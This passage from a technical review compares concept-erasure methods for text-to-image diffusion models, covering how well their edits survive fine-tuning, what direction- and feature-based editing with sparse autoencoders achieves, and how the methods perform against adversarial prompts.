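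The same study also tested UCE on FLUX, where it reduced unsafe images from 11 to 3 out of 50. Fine-tuning the edited model raised the number to 7, compared with 9 for a fine-tuned model without the edit.

He and colleagues also tested ReFACT, which edits the text encoder, and concluded that UCE's edits last longer, but they tested the two methods on different tasks. They used UCE to remove unsafe content and balance the gender of people in different professions, and ReFACT to change facts and the appearance of objects. They also report that the edits to facts and appearance were less sensitive to fine-tuning than the gender edits, which suggests instead that ReFACT's edits last longer.

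It's also unclear which weights LoRA and DoRA changed. He and colleagues say in the main text that they applied both methods only to the text encoder, but in the appendix they say that the text encoder stayed frozen. If the main text is right, LoRA weakened UCE's edit without changing the matrices that UCE had rewritten. That is possible because UCE calculates its edit for particular text vectors, and a retrained encoder produces different ones.

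### Which edits lasted?

*Erased but Recoverable* compares more methods on the same task. The researchers erased nudity, guns or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then taught each edited model to draw one particular dog. They used 200 steps of DreamBooth, a method for adding a new subject from a few pictures. The table gives the share of ordinary prompts that produced the erased concept before and after this training:

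| Method | Nudity | Guns | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% → 50% | 2% → 24% | 2% → 8% |
| UCE | 28% → 54% | 8% → 10% | 2% → 2% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 52% → 83% | 26% → 30% | 32% → 40% |
| SPM | 44% → 58% | 22% → 24% | 42% → 50% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% → 30% | 0% → 14% | 2% → 8% |
| ResAlign | 12% → 14% | 4% → 8% | 8% → 10% |
| SHACE | 2% → 6% | 0% → 6% | 0% → 4% |

Training on a dog brought back unrelated concepts, even when the original edit had removed them well. Co-Erasing had almost eliminated nudity, but after this training it returned for 30% of ordinary prompts, and UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate rose from 12% to 77%.

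ResAlign and SHACE, both designed to withstand fine-tuning, lasted best overall. ResAlign simulates later fine-tuning during the edit. SHACE, which the paper introduces, freezes the 30 attention heads whose outputs change least when users fine-tune the original model. The theory is that later training tends to restore these heads to their original behaviour, which would undo any edit stored in them.

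The researchers tested this theory by freezing different heads while erasing guns:

| Heads frozen during the edit | Ordinary prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 34% | 4% → 44% |
| 20 most stable | 4% → 4% | 14% → 18% |
| 30 most stable (SHACE) | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |
| 50 most stable | 6% → 6% | 20% → 22% |
| 30 at random | 2% → 4% | 34% → 42% |
| 30 least stable | 0% → 4% | 28% → 38% |

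Freezing some heads clearly helped, but on ordinary prompts it didn't matter which ones. Guns still hardly returned when the 30 least stable heads were frozen and all the most stable ones were left open to editing, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. With fitted prompts, the choice mattered mainly before fine-tuning, when the prompts succeeded 10% of the time against SHACE and 34% against the random selection. Fine-tuning raised these rates by similar amounts, 6 and 8 points. The 2-point difference may be a single image, since all these scores are multiples of 2%, which is consistent with 50 prompts.

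Freezing the stable heads also made ESD more durable. The share of ordinary prompts for which guns returned fell from 24% to 10%, although UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell only from 51% to 45%. SHACE's own results held up when DreamBooth training continued for 600 steps. The researchers acknowledge that neither SHACE nor other weight edits can guarantee that a concept stays away if someone trains the model on it.

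### Does granularity predict persistence?

The two fine-tuning studies can't answer this because they didn't test CAD, ConceptPrune, TRuST or any other method that selects single weights or neurons. Their results show that edits to whole layers can differ greatly in how well they last. UCE's removal of guns survived DreamBooth much better than ESD's, but ESD did better on nudity, where its rate rose by 6 points and UCE's by 26. The experiment with frozen heads suggests that leaving part of the network out of an edit can help the edit last, but it varied how much of the network could change, not the size of the unit being edited.

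Setting a weight to zero might sound more permanent than changing its value, but ordinary training can reverse it. In a linear layer with outputs $y_i=\sum_j w_{ij}x_j$, the gradient of the training loss $L$ for one weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\,x_j$$

A weight's gradient isn't multiplied by the weight itself, so further training still updates weights that CAD or ConceptPrune has set to zero, and they can become nonzero again.

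Deleting a larger unit could last longer. If an editor zeroes every weight and bias leading into a hidden activation in a feed-forward layer, and every weight leading out of it, the activation is always zero. The outgoing weights then receive no gradient, and neither do the incoming weights and bias, because the network's output doesn't depend on them. Full fine-tuning would leave the activation switched off, although the rest of the network could still learn to replace its function.

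## Is a direction or a feature a better unit than a layer or a weight?

Layers, neurons and weights are convenient units because a network is built from them, but a concept may not correspond to any one of them. One neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, and one concept may change the outputs of many neurons. In that case the concept corresponds to a direction, which is a particular pattern of outputs across all the neurons in a layer. A layer with 768 neurons can have far more than 768 directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, so it can represent more concepts than it has neurons.

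### Two concepts that share two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and outputs (0.8, 0.6) for Van Gogh and (0.8, −0.6) for Monet. Switching off the first neuron shortens both vectors by 40%, to (0, 0.6) and (0, −0.6). Switching off the second leaves (0.8, 0) for both, so later layers can no longer distinguish the two painters.

Removing Van Gogh's direction works much better. The overlap between the two vectors is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28. Subtracting the part of each vector that lies along Van Gogh's direction removes his style completely and turns Monet into (0.58, −0.77), which still has 96% of its original length. Monet moves by 0.28, the same amount as the overlap. Working with directions avoids the problem of shared neurons, but removing one concept still damages others that overlap with it.

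UCE and SPEED already work with directions, since they edit a matrix using the text vectors of the target and the protected concepts. Newer methods try to find better directions or move along them more carefully.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. It converts an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $z$ and then tries to reconstruct $x$:

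$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest numbers. Each entry of $z$ is called a feature, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it represents. Because only a few features can be active at once, many come to respond to one recognisable thing each. A feature is more selective than a plain direction because it stays at zero unless the input activates it strongly enough.

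### SNCE: suppressing one feature of the text

*A Single Neuron Works* (He, Weng and colleagues, 2025) introduced SNCE, which trains a sparse autoencoder on the ninth block of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. The "single neuron" in the title is one of the autoencoder's 3,072 features, not a neuron of the diffusion model. Suppressing that feature can shift all 768 numbers in a text vector.

To find the right feature, SNCE compares 100 pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman". It discards every feature that is active without the target, then ranks the rest by how often and how strongly they respond. During generation, it subtracts the top feature's direction from the text vectors. The table gives nudity detections on I2P prompts and two scores on COCO prompts. FID here measures the distance from the unedited model's images:

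| Method | Nudity detections | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 646 | 31.3 | – |
| UCE | 186 | 29.9 | 22.9 |
| ESD | 121 | 30.9 | 16.9 |
| RECE | 66 | 31.0 | 18.3 |
| SNCE, one feature | 25 | 31.0 | 15.9 |
| SNCE, 20 features | 17 | 30.9 | 16.6 |

One feature accounted for most of the effect. However, the autoencoder's training data included I2P prompts, so its features may suit this test unusually well. COCO is also a poor test of concepts close to nudity, such as swimwear or classical statues. On violence, SNCE reduced the share of flagged images from 40.1% to 17.7%, a slightly worse result than ESD (16.7%) and RECE (14.2%).

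SNCE resisted adversarial prompts better than the methods it was compared with, but 42.6% of P4D prompts still produced nudity. The P4D prompts came from a published set of 151, so prompts designed specifically to attack SNCE might succeed more often.

### Features compared with plain directions

A single feature isn't always enough. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues, 2026) removes celebrities by combining several features from the same block of the text encoder into a direction for each person. The method, CFS, measures how far each prompt token lies along that direction and subtracts only that amount, so tokens unrelated to the person hardly change.

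When they removed the concept of Elon Musk, they scored each setting by how much of him disappeared minus the damage to images of other people. With 5 to 30 features the score was usually close to zero, and with 48 it was 0.375. The exception was a selection that fully discounted features that other prompts also activate, which scored 0.360 with only 20 features.

The same paper tests whether the autoencoder is needed at all. Shivam and colleagues applied the same kind of correction directly to the text encoder's activations, with the same people, prompts and seeds:

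| Measure | With features | Without features |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of the target | 0.387 | 0.399 |
| Face similarity kept by related people | 0.848 | 0.722 |

The version with features preserved related people considerably better. The version without features removed slightly more of the target, which could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. It also scored slightly higher on the paper's combined measure, which gives little weight to such small amounts of damage.

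### Training the suppression into the weights

SNCE and CFS don't change any weights, so anyone who has the model can run it without them. Two papers from 2026 instead use features to guide training, then discard the autoencoder.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PEAK*, trained the U-Net to push the target's features $F$ towards zero and keep all the others at their original values $z^0$:

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F} z_f^2+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|\bar F|}\sum_{f\notin F}(z_f-z_f^0)^2$$

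where $\bar F$ is the set of other features. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, nudity detections on I2P fell from 582 to 6, compared with 138 for UCE, and the CLIP score on COCO fell only from 26.6 to 26.5. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 16% of cases, compared with 86% for UCE. For a cartoon character, features brought no clear advantage. Both methods removed Snoopy almost completely, and accuracy on retained concepts was 94.8% for PEAK and 95.1% for UCE. For Van Gogh, both left about 14% of the target, but PEAK kept 81.6% accuracy on retained concepts and UCE 73.3%.

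Concept Acupuncturist, the method of Xiahou and colleagues, trains a single block of the U-Net in four steps:

1. It runs prompts with and without the target through autoencoders for four blocks, and scores each feature by how much larger its share of the block's activity is with the target.
2. It selects the block with the highest-scoring feature, along with every feature in that block that scores at least a fifth as high.
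3. It multiplies those features by negative numbers and decodes the result into a corrected output for the block.
4. It trains the block to produce the corrected output for the target and its original output for other prompts.

The training uses the block's stored inputs and outputs, so it doesn't have to repeat the denoising process. This cut training time from 21 minutes to 11.

Xiahou and colleagues tested the method on nudity, Van Gogh, churches and parachutes. The table shows the average share of images in which a classifier no longer found the target, and the FID between the edited and original models' images of other things:

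| Method | SDXL-Turbo: removed | SDXL-Turbo: FID | SD 1.4: removed | SD 1.4: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 28% | 37.5 | 73% | 87.0 |
| UCE | 32% | 25.0 | 66% | 65.1 |
| ConceptPrune | 45% | 37.4 | 51% | 81.1 |
| Concept Acupuncturist | 69% | 30.5 | 95% | 82.3 |

The SDXL-Turbo results are for four denoising steps. The paper's headline gain of 36 percentage points is for one step, where the classifier failed to detect Van Gogh's style in 58% of the unedited model's images.

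Concept Acupuncturist removed far more than UCE in both models, but it also changed other images more. It removed more than ConceptPrune on SDXL-Turbo and changed other images less. Xiahou and colleagues tuned Concept Acupuncturist's strength and preservation settings for each concept but used the official implementations of the other methods, so part of its advantage may come from tuning.

They also report that it changes the target's features and preserves others more precisely than competing methods. They acknowledge that the measure may favour their approach, and the evidence is partly circular because the same kind of features guided the edit.

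Concept Acupuncturist selects only a few features but still changes about 350 million weights, 13.6% of the U-Net, because the chosen block is a stack of many layers. UCE changes 341 million weights and ConceptPrune 6.4 million. ConceptPrune also resisted adversarial nudity prompts better, with an average attack success rate of 2.8% compared with 8.6%, though these prompts had been fitted to a different model.

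### Rotating a matrix instead of adding to it

UCE and SPEED add a change to a key or value matrix $W$. OCE, the method in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, multiplies $W$ by an orthogonal matrix $P$, which rotates all the outputs together without changing their lengths. The paper describes this as rotating neurons, but it uses "neuron" for a column of $W$. A neuron is usually a row, and the rotation turns each row into a mixture of all the rows.

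The idea came from an experiment with the prompt "cat". Halving all the weights barely changed the image, while slightly rotating the whole matrix changed what the image showed. Rotating each column differently ruined the image. The researchers conclude that a concept depends mainly on direction, and that general image quality depends on the angles between columns. One concept and a few sample images are weak evidence for such broad claims.

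In its simplest form, OCE looks for the rotation that minimises

$$\lVert PWC_1-WC_*\rVert^2+\lVert PWC_0-WC_0\rVert^2,\qquad P^{T}P=I$$

where the columns of $C_1$, $C_*$ and $C_0$ are the text vectors of the targets, anchors and retained concepts. The solution comes from a singular value decomposition:

$$W\big(C_*C_1^{T}+C_0C_0^{T}\big)W^{T}=U\Sigma V^{T},\qquad P=UV^{T}$$

Rotation has a built-in limitation, because it preserves every distance between outputs. If it moves a target $c$ exactly to the old output of its anchor $a$, then

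$$\lVert PWa-Wa\rVert=\lVert PWa-PWc\rVert=\lVert Wa-Wc\rVert$$

so the anchor must move as far as the target did. For example, a quarter turn that takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) also takes (0, 1) to (−1, 0). A rotation can move a concept somewhere else, but it can't merge it with a concept that stays in place.

The full method therefore only discourages the targets from pointing outside the space that the anchors span, and doesn't require each target to match its anchor. The paper acknowledges that the resulting images may fall between concepts.

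OCE removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 4.3 seconds. The table gives the share of images in which a detector recognised the right person:

| Method | Erased celebrities | Retained celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| UCE | 58.7% | 76.8% |
| SPEED | 5.2% | 92.7% |
| Rotation that matches each target to its anchor | 7.6% | 91.4% |
| Full OCE | 3.4% | 94.4% |

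When OCE matched targets to anchors by rotation, it did slightly worse than SPEED, which uses an additive edit. OCE outperformed SPEED only with the looser objective. Testing an additive edit with that same objective would show whether rotation itself helps.

OCE also did well on single objects. Across five CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy on the target class fell to 4.6% with OCE and 14.0% with UCE, while accuracy on the other classes stayed above 98% with both.

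### Removing only what other concepts don't share

In the example with two neurons, removing Van Gogh's direction moved Monet because their directions overlap. CARE, introduced by Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, avoids most of this by choosing a different direction. It builds on AdaVD, which subtracts the target's direction $t$ from the cross-attention values during generation. CARE replaces $t$ with

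$$d=\Big(\tfrac1M B^{T}B+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t$$

where the rows of $B$ are the value vectors of $M$ retained concepts, normally six. The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that those concepts use heavily. The method then removes each value vector's component along $d$:

$$v\leftarrow v-\delta\,\frac{d\cdot v}{d\cdot d}\,d$$

where $\delta$ is close to zero for words unlike the target. With Monet as the only retained concept and $\delta=1$, the example gives:

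| Direction removed | Length left of Van Gogh | Monet moves by |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's own (AdaVD) | 0 | 0.28 |
| CARE with $\gamma=0.2$ | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| CARE as $\gamma$ approaches zero | 0.28 | 0 |

AdaVD and CARE make the same kind of change in the same layers, so a comparison between them has unusually few confounding differences. In one matched test of erasing Bruce Lee, CARE removed the concept better, with a CLIP score for his name of 17.19, compared with 18.95 for AdaVD. CARE also preserved images of Tom Cruise better, with an FID of 6.5, compared with 11.7 for AdaVD.

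CARE's stronger removal is surprising because it leaves more of the target's vector in place than AdaVD does. The remainder may describe a generic person, which could match the target's name less well than what AdaVD leaves.

CARE also preserved other artists' styles better than AdaVD in most cases. When Van Gogh was erased, CARE's FID for Caravaggio was 4.8, compared with 6.8 for AdaVD, but its FID for Andy Warhol was 8.6, compared with 8.4. Erasing several concepts was harder. With Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob as targets, Mickey's CLIP score was 22.6, compared with 19.7 for AdaVD and 26.6 for the unedited model.

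### The costs of using features and directions

Training an autoencoder took Shivam and colleagues about two hours. They could reuse it for all eight celebrities they removed, but they needed separate autoencoders for nudity and artistic styles. Xiahou and colleagues used published autoencoders for SDXL and SDXL-Turbo, so they didn't have to train their own. OCE and CARE don't need an autoencoder.

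A concept can also be split across several features. In SDXL-Turbo, Concept Acupuncturist selected two features each for nudity and Van Gogh, eight for churches and nine for parachutes. Xiahou and colleagues suggest that parachutes were harder to remove because their features are scattered. In SDXL, however, it also selected nine features for parachutes, and parachutes disappeared from every test image.

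Other features affect more than one concept. When Jiang and colleagues switched off three features they had identified for breasts, breast detections fell from 283 to 7, but armpit detections also fell from 115 to 38 and belly detections from 132 to 52. These features may respond to bare skin in general, or the model may have generated fully clothed figures without them. Similarly, Concept Acupuncturist sometimes removed the entire person when it was meant to remove nudity.

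A feature that detects a concept well can still work poorly for removing it. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tested SAeUron, which multiplies features in the U-Net by negative numbers during generation. A vision-language model found visible flaws in 57% of SAeUron's images, compared with 2% of the unedited model's. The researchers attribute this to activations outside the network's normal range.

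They then used the features only to locate the object, and replaced the activations there with activations from elsewhere in the same image. This reduced the share of flawed images to 16%. On *UnlearnCanvas* objects, the best version of this approach averaged 95.3% across removal and retention, barely ahead of the 94.3% for SalUn, which retrains about half the network's weights and uses no features.

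Like SNCE and CFS, SAeUron and CARE act only during generation, so they are just as easy to leave out. Shivam and colleagues intend CFS for companies that run the model on their own servers and say that it doesn't resist tampering. PEAK, Concept Acupuncturist and OCE instead put the edit into the weights. PEAK's developers call their edit persistent, meaning that it withstands adversarial prompts, not that it withstands further training.

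Methods that protect retained concepts also depend on which concepts the editor lists. Upman and colleagues erased Bruce Lee using different lists of people to protect. When the list contained people closely related to him, his CLIP score was 22.9 and Tom Cruise's FID was 10.0. Both were worse than the 17.2 and 6.5 from a list chosen to be separate from the target. If the listed people are too similar to the target, CARE also protects part of the target's identity. Setting $\gamma$ too low has a similar effect. At 0.05, Bruce Lee's CLIP score was 30.0, almost the same as in the unedited model.
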